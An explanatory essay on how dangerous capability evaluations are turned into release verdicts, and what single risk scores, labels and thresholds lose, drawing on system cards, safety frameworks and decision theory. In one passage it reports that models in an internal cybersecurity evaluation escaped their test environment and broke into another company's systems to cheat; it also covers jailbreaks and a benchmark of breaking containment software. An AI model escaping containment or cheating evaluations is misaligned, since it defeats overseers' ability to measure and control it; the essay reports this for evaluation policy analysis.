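# What is lost when dangerous capability evaluations are reported as single risk scores

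## From test results to a release decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before releasing a new model, and in some cases before letting their own staff use it. Most of the testing concerns biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. In automated AI research, AI does the work of AI researchers, which could speed up AI development and so upset the balance of power between states.

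A round of testing yields dozens of numbers and many pages of expert comment. Most people see only a short verdict, such as "below threshold", "High" cyber capability or "low" risk. People get from the numbers to the verdict in several steps, and each step requires a judgement that isn't in the test scores.

In biology, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model, reports results from two long virology tasks. The model had to design the whole process of acquiring a dangerous virus. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, measures how long a hacking task a model can finish without human help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the institute's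 finding that this length had been doubling every few months. For AI research, the independent evaluator METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5.2 a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, about training a small language model quickly. Based largely on that result, METR judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain about this.

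Tests vary in how long they take and how much they prove. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the industry's own association, describes three common approaches. A developer can quickly compare a new model's scores with those of an older model it already considers safe. It can test for a bottleneck, a skill that experts believe stands between a would-be attacker and success, such as practical laboratory technique. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack by comparing how often novices succeed at the work with and without the model. Simulation gives the most direct evidence of the three, but studies with human participants take much longer than automated tests.

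### The steps between a score and a verdict

In outline, a developer collects task scores and judges from them what the model can do. It then considers that ability within a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, what steps they would take, and what the AI model would add. Finally, it accounts for its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and decides whether to release the model.

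The score itself depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that testers may allow a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have. Refusals also lower scores, so Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual training to decline harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Small changes to a test can also change which model scores higher. When Anthropic updated its version of a virology question set, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic attaches no meaning to the difference, which seems right, but a reader who saw only one pair of scores might have thought that one model was more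 capable.

Some uncertainty is statistical. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported METR's estimate that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which newer models have since overtaken, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

A harder problem is whether the tasks resemble real misuse. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene synthesis companies. Anthropic says the automatic grader may pass designs that would not yield a working virus and reject approaches that might be valid. Models can also cheat. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped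 them cheat. A score from that run would have counted stolen answers as solved problems and left out the break-in, which was much better evidence of what the models could do.

Next, someone has to judge the model's ability from the scores. Developers usually do this by comparing the model with a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. They set out the thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The thresholds are described in words, so applying them takes judgement. For example, OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, one of which is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems without human help. Test results can't determine how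 many systems count as "many". When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, it cited test results "in addition to expert assessments".

Expert opinion can outweigh test scores. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could substitute for the rare specialists needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. On an RNA design task relevant to that threshold, Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. Anthropic still placed the model below the threshold, because the people who worked with it found that it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made confident estimates that proved to be guesses. The experts disagreed on some points. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4. Anthropic's reasoning is defensible, since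 a two-hour task with a clear goal is very different from a weapons programme. But the decision depends on reviewers' opinions of the model's weaknesses, and readers can't tell this from "below threshold". For automated AI research, Anthropic has gone further and stopped running its older automated tests, on which recent models had surpassed the best human results. It now relies most on its own staff's daily experience of using the model.

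The threat model adds facts about the world outside the laboratory. CSIS considers what an attacker already has, such as money, expertise, materials and equipment, and asks which of the missing pieces the AI supplies. A novice and a state weapons programme can therefore get very different things from the same model. Both can also get less than a test suggests, because there is a real gap between writing a plan and carrying it out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage practical work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

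Risk scores also leave out the number of attackers. Suppose a model raises each attacker's chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent. On average, that adds 0.1 successful attacks if there are ten attackers and 10 if there are a thousand. Testers can measure this change in the chance of success, at least in principle. Intelligence agencies and criminologists would have to estimate how many people would try, and their estimates would be mostly guesswork.

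A release decision also depends on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. One capability result therefore covers two products with different risks. Any rating of a safeguard's strength is a judgement, because testers can only report the attacks they tried. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of the earlier Fable 5.1, where a jailbreak is a way of talking a model past its restrictions. That finding depends on how hard people looked as well as on how strong the safeguards are.

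Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic put the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1 at "low, but still not negligible". A company then has to decide what to do, and its decision can differ from what the rating alone would suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. The company still released it, with stronger protections that included controls on OpenAI's own internal use. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for novel weapons but still restricted access to some of the model's biology capabilities.

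### Risk, capability and the baseline

The definition of risk that many engineers use comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They argued that a person who asks about a risk is asking three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each answer is a triplet, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

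*R* = {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …}

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives an example in which the scenario is a fire or explosion, the likelihood is 0.01 percent, and the consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, and some harm to the environment and to reputation.

Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula for risk, "probability times consequence". A 1 percent chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths both come to one expected death, but few people would prepare for them in the same way. They wrote that a single number is "not a big enough concept" to communicate risk. They also separated frequency, which an observer can count over repeated trials, from probability, which measures a state of knowledge. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics to count, so the probabilities in this field are degrees of belief, which people should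 base on evidence.

On this definition, a capability score at most partly answers the question of what can happen. Ziosi and colleagues make the same point about current capability tests, which measure what a model can do but cannot by themselves express risk. Kaplan and Garrick use the ocean to explain the difference between a hazard, which is a source of danger, and a risk. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on a liner. A dangerous capability is like the ocean, and safeguards are like the ship. Kaplan and Garrick add that better safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

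A risk estimate should also state its baseline. In an invented example, the chance of a biological attack killing at least 100 people next year is 5 in 10,000 if a company releases its model and 4 in 10,000 if it does not. The absolute risk with the release is 5 in 10,000, and the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds, is 1 in 10,000. A company deciding on a release mainly needs the marginal figure, while a health ministry deciding how many vaccines to stockpile needs the absolute one.

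Much then depends on what counts as existing "without it". A developer might compare its model with a web search, or with a rival's model already on sale. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If each release may be slightly riskier than the last, whichever company made it, the total risk can rise a long way without any single increase looking large.

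### One result in five formats

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution, contrasts qualitative risk assessments, which end in adjectives such as "small", with quantitative ones, which can describe a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes. AI developers and their critics use or propose five main formats for reporting risk.

Suppose a model scores 0.72 on biology tasks, where its developer set the threshold for concern at 0.80, as well as 0.60 on cybersecurity and 0.30 on AI research. The developer's staff think that the model would help a novice little but would save a trained biologist some weeks of work. They estimate that releasing it would add 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a mass-casualty attack.

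| Format | What it is | The invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | A statement of which side of a capability threshold the model falls on | "Below the biology threshold." |
| Composite score | One number calculated from several test results or several kinds of harm | "Overall: 54 out of 100." |
| Risk level | A grade from an ordered list | "Biological risk: low." |
| Probability distribution | Probabilities for harms of different sizes, often drawn as an exceedance curve, a graph showing for each size of harm the probability that harm will be at least that large | "Added chance next year of an attack with at least 100 deaths: 1 in 10,000. With at least 10,000 deaths: 1 in 200,000. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten." |
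| Scenario account | A step-by-step description of how a particular harm could come about | "A trained biologist with a laboratory asks the model why an experiment keeps failing, and splits up the questions so that the filters miss them. This saves some weeks. The biologist must still obtain the starting material, which suppliers screen." |

All five lines are true of the same model. The composite is a plain average, so it would still be 54 if the biology and AI research scores were swapped, but a biosecurity expert would then be much less worried about the model. The scenario account is the only line from which an engineer could learn which safeguard to repair, but it doesn't indicate how likely the scenario is.

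### Who reads the reports

A company's leaders use the results to decide whether to release the model, release it only to vetted users, add safeguards, test further, or hold it back. Regulators decide whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, and whether to step in. Outside reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the verdict and sometimes conclude that it does not, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did of a February 2026 report. Customers who build products on a model want to know what operational and legal risks they are taking on. Members of the public and campaign groups decide how far to trust these companies and whether to press for stricter rules.

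These readers also know different things. Kaplan and Garrick described a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox was perfectly safe, because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. They concluded that risk is relative to the observer. Anthropic bases its judgement about automated AI research partly on internal measurements, and it removed many of these from the public version of its risk report because it considers them sensitive. A regulator or customer who reads "low" in that version has to take part of the reasoning on trust.

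Anthropic and OpenAI both publish system cards with their models. Anthropic also periodically publishes a company-wide report covering all its models, most recently the *Risk Report* of August 2026. Safety frameworks are more widespread. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the Frontier Model Forum lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among those with frameworks.

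Developers' frameworks began as a voluntary practice but now have some legal backing. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues add that the law is still unclear about what would count as a violation.

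## What a release decision needs to know

A report on dangerous capabilities exists so that someone can decide what to do with a model. Kaplan and Garrick argued that it makes no sense to call a risk acceptable outside such a decision. A rational person takes on a risk only for the benefits that come with it. Even then, the risk is unacceptable if the person could get the same benefits more safely or reduce the danger at small cost. They advised listing the options, with the costs, benefits and risks of each, and picking the best. That option's risk is acceptable, and the risks of the other options are not, "even if smaller".

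Ziosi and colleagues also list finer variations on the five options already mentioned (release, more safeguards, vetted users only, delay or further testing). These include gradual release and hosted access, where users reach the model through the company's servers and never hold a copy.

Each option calls for different information. Whether to add safeguards depends on how much of the harm they would prevent. Restricting access helps only if the danger comes from people who would fail vetting. Delay makes sense if something useful will happen in the meantime, such as software companies fixing the flaws the model can find. Further testing is worth doing only if the results could change the choice. In *Decision Analysis*, an account of the field he helped found, Raiffa (2002) regretted that his 1968 textbook had neglected how people come up with options. Safety verdicts have a similar gap.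 A reader told that a model's risk is "acceptable" learns that the company thinks it may release the model, but can't tell whether restricting or delaying it would have been better.

### When one number is enough

The simplest way to compare options is by expected cost. This requires a common scale for harm and money, and the choice of scale is contested when the harm includes deaths. Given a scale, the expected harm *H* of releasing a model is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.

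Now suppose that more safeguards would cost *C*, counting engineering time, lost sales and the nuisance to honest users, and would remove a fraction *r* of the expected harm. The two options cost:

- release as is: *H*
- release with more safeguards: *C* + (1 − *r*)*H*

Safeguards reduce the total expected loss when the harm they prevent, *rH*, is greater than their cost, *C*, which means *H* must be greater than *C*/*r*. If *C* is 30 and *r* is 0.8, the cut-off is 37.5. For a model with an expected harm of 50, the expected loss is 50 without safeguards and 40 with them, so the company should add them. For a model with an expected harm of 20, the expected loss is 20 without safeguards and 34 with them, so the company should not add them.

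Here the company only needs to know whether *H* is above or below 37.5. It doesn't need the exact value, and it doesn't need to know whether the harm would come from a virus or a cyberattack, or whether it is a likely small harm or an unlikely large one. A short verdict works best in situations like this, and plenty of routine decisions are similar.

But expected harm, *H*, is enough to decide only if several conditions hold. The person choosing must know the costs, have two fixed options, and have no chance to learn more first. Harm must count in proportion to its size, so that ten times the harm is ten times as bad. The safeguards must also remove the same share of expected harm whatever its source, and this condition fails easily. Suppose that restricting a model to vetted organisations costs 20 and prevents nine tenths of the harm that unvetted users would do. If all of an expected harm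 of 50 comes from unvetted users, restriction reduces the total of cost and harm from 50 to 25. If it all comes from vetted organisations, for example because thieves steal their login details, restriction raises the total to 70. A company that knew only that *H* was 50 couldn't tell whether to restrict the model.

### Two models with the same score

A subtler problem arises when the company can learn more before deciding. Suppose there are two models. Model A will certainly cause harm of 50. Model B has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 500 and otherwise causes none. Both have an expected harm of 50, so any report that gives only expected harm gives them the same score. As above, safeguards cost 30 and reduce harm by 80 percent. The company can also pay 10 for a test that reveals how much harm the model would cause before it chooses.

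| Option | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Release as is | 50 | 0.1 × 500 = 50 |
| Add safeguards | 30 + 10 = 40 | 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 40 |
| Test, then choose | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 + 0.1 × 130 = 23 |

Testing model A wastes 10, because the company already knows what the test will show and adds the safeguards anyway. With model B, nine times in ten the test shows that the model is harmless, and the company saves the cost of the safeguards. If the test instead shows that the model is dangerous, the company pays 30 for safeguards and bears the remaining harm of 100, for a total of 130. Including the price of the test, the average loss from model B is 23, compared with 40 without testing.

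So the two models have the same score, but the answer to "should we test more?" is yes for model B and no for model A. Decision analysts call the improvement a piece of information brings its value of information, and Ronald Howard of Stanford showed how to calculate it in 1966. For model B, the test lowers the expected loss from 40 to 13, before counting the cost of running it, so it is worth up to 27. For model A it is worth nothing, because information that could not change the decision has no value to the person deciding.

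Raiffa taught business students to draw such problems as a tree with four steps: choose a test, see the result, choose an action, and find out the truth. The tree also works for imperfect tests, which matters because no real evaluation reveals the harm for certain. Suppose a test of model B would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it were harmless. After an alarm, the chance that B is dangerous rises from 10 percent to 33 percent, and the company should add safeguards. After a clean result, it falls to about 1.4 percent, and the company should release B as is. The expected cost is then 32.1, including 10 for the test, which is still less than 40.

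Now suppose that the testers elicit the model's capabilities poorly, so the test would catch a dangerous model only half the time. The expected cost rises to 46.9, and the company would do better to skip the test and add the safeguards. If the test would catch a dangerous model only 40 percent of the time, it has no value even if it is free. A clean result would still leave an expected harm of about 38.5, above the cut-off of 37.5, so the company would add safeguards whatever the result. Yet a reader who saw only "tested, no alarm" would probably be reassured.

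Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, send the patient home or order another test. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes a model that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced in 1975, in which a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that they later defined two cut-offs for the probability of disease. The doctor should rule out the disease without testing if the probability is below the lower cut-off, and start treatment without testing if it is above the upper one. For models like B, with a possible harm of 500 and a perfect test, the cut-offs are a 2.7 percent and a 67 percent chance of danger. The company should test any model that falls between them, which is a wide range because the burden of testing is small compared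 with the harm.

Tests can also lose their value when an organisation is slow to act on the results. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one firm's evaluation programme for five months, during which the firm received findings every fortnight but changed its live system only three times. The paper suggests that the firm lacked capacity for repairs more than it lacked information, but acknowledges that each change may have included many repairs, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Still, a developer planning more tests could usefully review what it has done about earlier results.

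### Whose costs are in the verdict

So far safeguards have cost 30. Suppose a second company, with a different product, would have to pay 60 for safeguards that work equally well. Its cut-off is then 75. If its model has an expected harm of 50, the total expected loss is 50 if it releases the model as is and 70 if it adds safeguards, so it should release the model as is.

Both companies could have the same evidence and reason without error. One would call an expected harm of 50 unacceptable without more safeguards, and the other would call it acceptable. The word "acceptable" therefore describes the model and the company's own costs together, and a reader can't separate them. (The second company has even more reason to test a model like B. Testing would cut its expected cost from 50 to 26, because it would avoid paying for expensive safeguards on a model that will probably turn out harmless.)

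A company's release decision can also be self-serving, because the company pays for safeguards itself while most of the harm from a pandemic or a large cyberattack would fall on other people. Suppose the first company, whose safeguards cost 30, counts harm to outsiders at half its actual value. It will treat an expected harm to outsiders of 50 as 25, which is below its cut-off, and release the model without more safeguards. The company could then report "acceptable risk" without making any false statement about the model.

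Medicine hasn't solved this problem either. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile varies with how individual doctors and patients weigh risks and benefits. Despite repeated attempts to measure this threshold, researchers still don't agree on a method. But a patient who is told there is a 20 percent chance of disease can apply their own weights, which they can't do if they are told only that no treatment is needed. Developers could likewise report their estimate of harm separately from their view of what is worth doing about it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some rules, including the European Commission's, already require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a release. If those reasons include how the company weighed harms and benefits, a regulator can redo the calculation with different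 weights.

### What Blackwell proved

The mathematician David Blackwell proved a general result which shows that the problem with single scores is not limited to the invented numbers for models A and B.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, defined an experiment as a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each possible state of the world. A safety report fits this definition if the states are the amounts of harm the model could cause and the observations are the report's possible contents. Following three other mathematicians, Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if it lets people do at least as well in every decision, whatever the available actions and losses.

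Coarsening a report means adding random error to its possible results or merging some of them, so that scores of 0.41 and 0.72, for example, both become "below threshold". Blackwell showed that coarsening never helps an ideal decision maker, and that it makes at least one possible decision worse unless the lost detail was irrelevant to the harm.

Coarsening a report never helps its reader, because someone with the full report can coarsen it themselves and then do whatever a reader of the coarse version would have done. They usually also have strategies that the other reader lacks.

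A single label can lead to worse release decisions when it covers findings that imply different chances of harm. Suppose "low risk" covers two equally common kinds of finding, one implying a 2 percent chance of a harm of 500 and the other a 10 percent chance. If safeguards cost 40 and prevent the harm, a company should release the 2 percent models as they are, since their expected harm is 10, and add safeguards to the 10 percent models, whose expected harm is 50. A company that sees only the label has to treat every model as having a 6 percent chance, which means an expected harm of 30, so it adds no safeguards. It then bears an expected loss of 50 on each 10 percent model, when it could have spent 40 on safeguards. A company that adds safeguards only when the chance of harm is above 20 percent would lose nothing from the label, because it would release both kinds of model without safeguards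 anyway. But whenever a label merges findings that imply different chances of harm, some company's cut-off could fall between them.

The general proof is geometric. A modern version in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) plots everything that a reader of the coarse report could achieve, which forms a solid region with no dents. If the coarse report has lost something relevant, a reader of the full report can reach a point outside that region. A flat surface then fits between the point and the region, and its slope gives the payoffs of a decision in which the full report does strictly better. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this half of the theorem only for two possible states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with extending it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and then removes that restriction.

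The 1951 paper also shows that if the world could be in *N* states, a report can be reduced to *N* numbers without any loss to any reader. These numbers are in effect the probabilities of the states, calculated from equal starting odds, and readers who started with other odds can convert them. Because the probabilities add up to one, *N* − 1 of them are enough. So if there are only two possibilities, harmless or dangerous to a known degree, a single probability is enough for every reader and every decision. Models A and B involve three possible amounts of harm (0, 50 and 500), so a report that covers both needs only two numbers.

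Blackwell showed that the theorem's ranking also holds for readers who judge each option by its worst expected loss across the states instead of averaging over them, as a cautious regulator might.

The theorem can't rank every pair of reports. It ranks a full set of test results above a pass or fail verdict derived from them, because the verdict is a coarsening of the results, but it doesn't rank a risk level against a composite score if neither can be worked out from the other. Blackwell remarked that with three or more states the condition for a ranking is very demanding, and gave an example in which an arbitrarily small change destroys the ranking. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies this to AI systems that advise people, and warns against forcing two systems onto a single scale when neither is better for every decision. Similarly, many reporting formats can be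 compared only for a particular reader making a particular decision.

### Readers with limited attention

Decision makers in AI companies and governments are short of time, and a long report may leave them worse informed than a short one. *From More to Better* (2026), on testing digital products, acknowledges that new evaluations are needed to cover new tasks and failures, but that every addition makes the results harder to interpret as a whole.

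Economists have formalized this reply. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning adviser who informs a reader for whom paying attention takes effort. The adviser cares only about the quality of the reader's decision, not the reader's effort. The adviser should always provide everything when there is only one issue to understand, but when there are several, it can be better to withhold some information so that the reader attends to the rest. Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), works out which reports such a reader will willingly read in full.

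Better information can also harm the decisions of readers who misinterpret evidence. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) cites a proof that, for a broad class of people who do not update their beliefs by the standard laws of probability, there is always some decision in which better information leads to a worse outcome.

These results justify leaving things out of a report, but they are a weaker defence of single scores than they seem. The adviser in *Attention Management* has no stake in what the reader decides, whereas a developer usually wants to release its model. And a reason to trim a report to its most useful parts doesn't justify reducing it to one number, let alone the number the developer would choose.

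A reader who sees a short verdict may also stop looking further. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that a signal with only two values can make the final decision worse than no signal at all. The numbers for model B illustrate how. Suppose a regulator counts every cost, can commission the perfect test for 10, and knows only that the chance of danger is 10 percent. The regulator should test. Dangerous models then get safeguards, and the expected harm is 10.

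Now suppose the regulator gets a pass or fail verdict before deciding whether to test. The model has a five in six chance of passing. The chance that it is dangerous is 2 percent if it passes and 50 percent if it fails. Since 2 percent is below the lower cut-off of 2.7 percent, the test is no longer worth running after a pass, so the regulator approves the model untested and tests it only if it fails. Expected harm rises from 10 to 16.7, even though the regulator has more information.

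The regulator hasn't made a mistake, because the savings on tests and safeguards outweigh the extra harm and the total expected cost falls from 23 to 20.8. But the people exposed to that harm might judge the trade-off differently. *Does AI Help or Harm?* recommends that anyone auditing such advice record how much further checking people do after receiving it, as well as what they decide. A safety regulator could ask for the same records after a "low risk" rating.

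Simplicity also makes commitments easier to check, which is probably a stronger reason for it. If a company promises in advance to hold back any model that crosses a stated threshold, outsiders can later check whether it kept its word. They could hardly do so if it had promised only to weigh all the evidence carefully. But a checkable promise needs only a clear trigger, which the company can publish alongside the results behind it.

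### When expected harm is the wrong summary

All the calculations so far multiply probability by consequence, which Kaplan and Garrick objected to. Economists call people risk averse if they would pay more to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing 500 than to avoid a certain loss of 50.

Risk aversion can change the release decision. Suppose the company whose safeguards cost 60 counts each unit of harm beyond the first 100 as three. Model A's expected loss is still 50 if released as is and 70 with safeguards. For model B, a harm of 500 now counts as 1,300, so the expected loss is 130 if released as is and still 70 with safeguards. The company should release A as is and add safeguards to B, even though the two models have the same expected harm before weighting.

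People disagree about how far risk aversion should go. If every death is equally bad, it is hard to see why 10,000 deaths in one disaster should count for more than 10,000 deaths in separate accidents. One answer is that very large disasters do extra damage, by overwhelming hospitals or bringing down governments, and that a full estimate of harm would already include this. A government that oversees hundreds of small, unrelated risks can reasonably go by averages, because good and bad luck will roughly cancel out, but it can't do that with a single risk large enough to outweigh all the others. *From More to Better* applies a modest version of this idea to ordinary products, where a rare but damaging failure may be enough to block a launch even if average quality has improved.

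To build risk aversion into the score, evaluators can weight large harms more heavily before averaging. Kaplan and Garrick describe how to do this but advise caution, because averaging still loses a great deal of information. They wondered whether it would be better to show people the risks of two designs side by side, say how much more the safer one costs, and ask whether the extra safety is worth that much to them. A weighted score also brings back the problem of whose losses count in the verdict, since somebody has to choose the weights.

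A company that hosts its model can withdraw it when trouble appears, but one that publishes the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes the model work, can't call the copies back. Anything it learns afterwards comes too late to change that irreversible decision. With model A, committing early loses nothing, because there is nothing left to learn. With model B, a company that commits today has an expected loss of at least 40, while one that first spends 10 on finding out has an expected loss of 23. The same arithmetic applies to delay, if waiting adds a loss of 10 and the truth emerges in the meantime. Expected harm is 50 in every case, so it doesn't help the company decide whether to wait.

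For extreme harms such as a global pandemic, expected harm may depend almost entirely on one very small probability. Changing that probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 makes the expected harm ten times larger, and there may be no evidence that favours either figure. A reader who sees the probability and the size of the harm separately can at least tell that the total rests on a guess.

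## Reporting pass or fail against a capability threshold

The simplest result a developer can publish is whether a model is above or below a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. An earlier version also had Low and Medium, and the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* described their removal as a loss. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish once connected to the right equipment. In cybersecurity, a High model removes the bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against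 reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model either meets the condition about "many" well-defended systems described earlier, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In AI research, a High model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too.

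Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had a similar structure. Its lower weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The higher one was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and also sets lower early-warning scores, which a model is meant to reach before it reaches the level. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early-warning score for cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical capability level.

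### From an ability to a pass mark

No company can ethically test whether a novice could build a biological weapon with its model, so it has to choose substitute tests. OpenAI hypothesizes that the main obstacle for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn at the bench and seldom write down. It therefore uses four sets of questions about laboratory work, most of them about diagnosing failed experiments.

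For each test, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score which, if reached, suggests that a model may have reached the capability threshold. For one set of virology questions, the nonprofit SecureBio had tested 36 expert virologists. They averaged 22.1 percent, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 percent. OpenAI rounded this to 31 percent and used it as the indicative threshold.

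Then it runs the tests. The GPT-6 Astra system card from OpenAI gives these results for the High threshold in biology:

| Test | Alarm | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

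The last column matters because Astra refused some of the questions. On the test of unwritten knowledge, Astra scores above the alarm threshold only if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI uses this higher score, which is the cautious choice. Counted this way, Astra exceeded three of the four alarm thresholds, and OpenAI treats it as High.

Even when a test sets off an alarm, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs closer study, such as a laboratory trial. The committee then recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

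A careful developer also leaves a safety margin, because models improve between tests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) or after six months of improvements in techniques for getting better results from a model. To pass, a model had to be far enough below the threshold that widely available techniques were unlikely to raise it to the threshold before the next assessment. Anthropic admitted it was very difficult to estimate how much such techniques might improve a model.

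### How often a dangerous model passes

A margin is also needed because of luck. Suppose a developer gives a model 20 tasks and raises the alarm if it solves 10 or more. The aim is to catch any model that can solve at least half of all tasks of this kind. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent ought to set off the alarm, and on average it would solve 12. But it will sometimes have a bad run. If each task is an independent trial, the chance of solving exactly *k* of them is

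C(20, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from 20. Adding this up for every *k* from 0 to 9 gives about 13 percent. So roughly one time in eight, the developer would report that a model was below the line when it was well above it.

More tasks make this error less likely. With 100 tasks and an alarm at 50 successes, the same model would score below the alarm less than 2 percent of the time. But good tasks take a lot of work to write, and real test sets can be very small. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, which tests whether a model can break through the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain models, has 22 targets. Astra succeeded on 10 of them. If the 22 were a random sample of such targets, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 65 percent.

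The other remedy is to set the alarm at a lower score. A model with a true success rate exactly at the 50 percent threshold solves 6 or fewer of the 20 tasks about 6 percent of the time, and 5 or fewer about 2 percent of the time. A developer who will accept at most a 5 percent chance of clearing such a model must therefore set the alarm at 6. This causes many more false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 40 percent would set off an alarm at 10 about 24 percent of the time, and an alarm at 6 about 87 percent of the time.

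### "Cannot rule out"

To be equally confident that a model is above the line, the developer needs to see at least 15 successes. A score from 6 to 14 doesn't justify either conclusion, so the developer can honestly report only that it can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. With 100 tasks, this uncertain range shrinks to scores from 42 to 58, but it never disappears. The calculation also accounts only for chance. If the tasks imitate real misuse poorly, adding more of them makes the score more precise without making it a better measure of the model's capability for real misuse.

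A framework has to specify what happens in this middle range. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company. To rule out a threshold, Anthropic had to show that:

- it had mapped the most likely and most serious threat models, and was not neglecting any that carried substantial risk
- its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and the results did not come from flaws in the tests
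- researchers with resources like those of a realistic attacker could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even after removing its safety training
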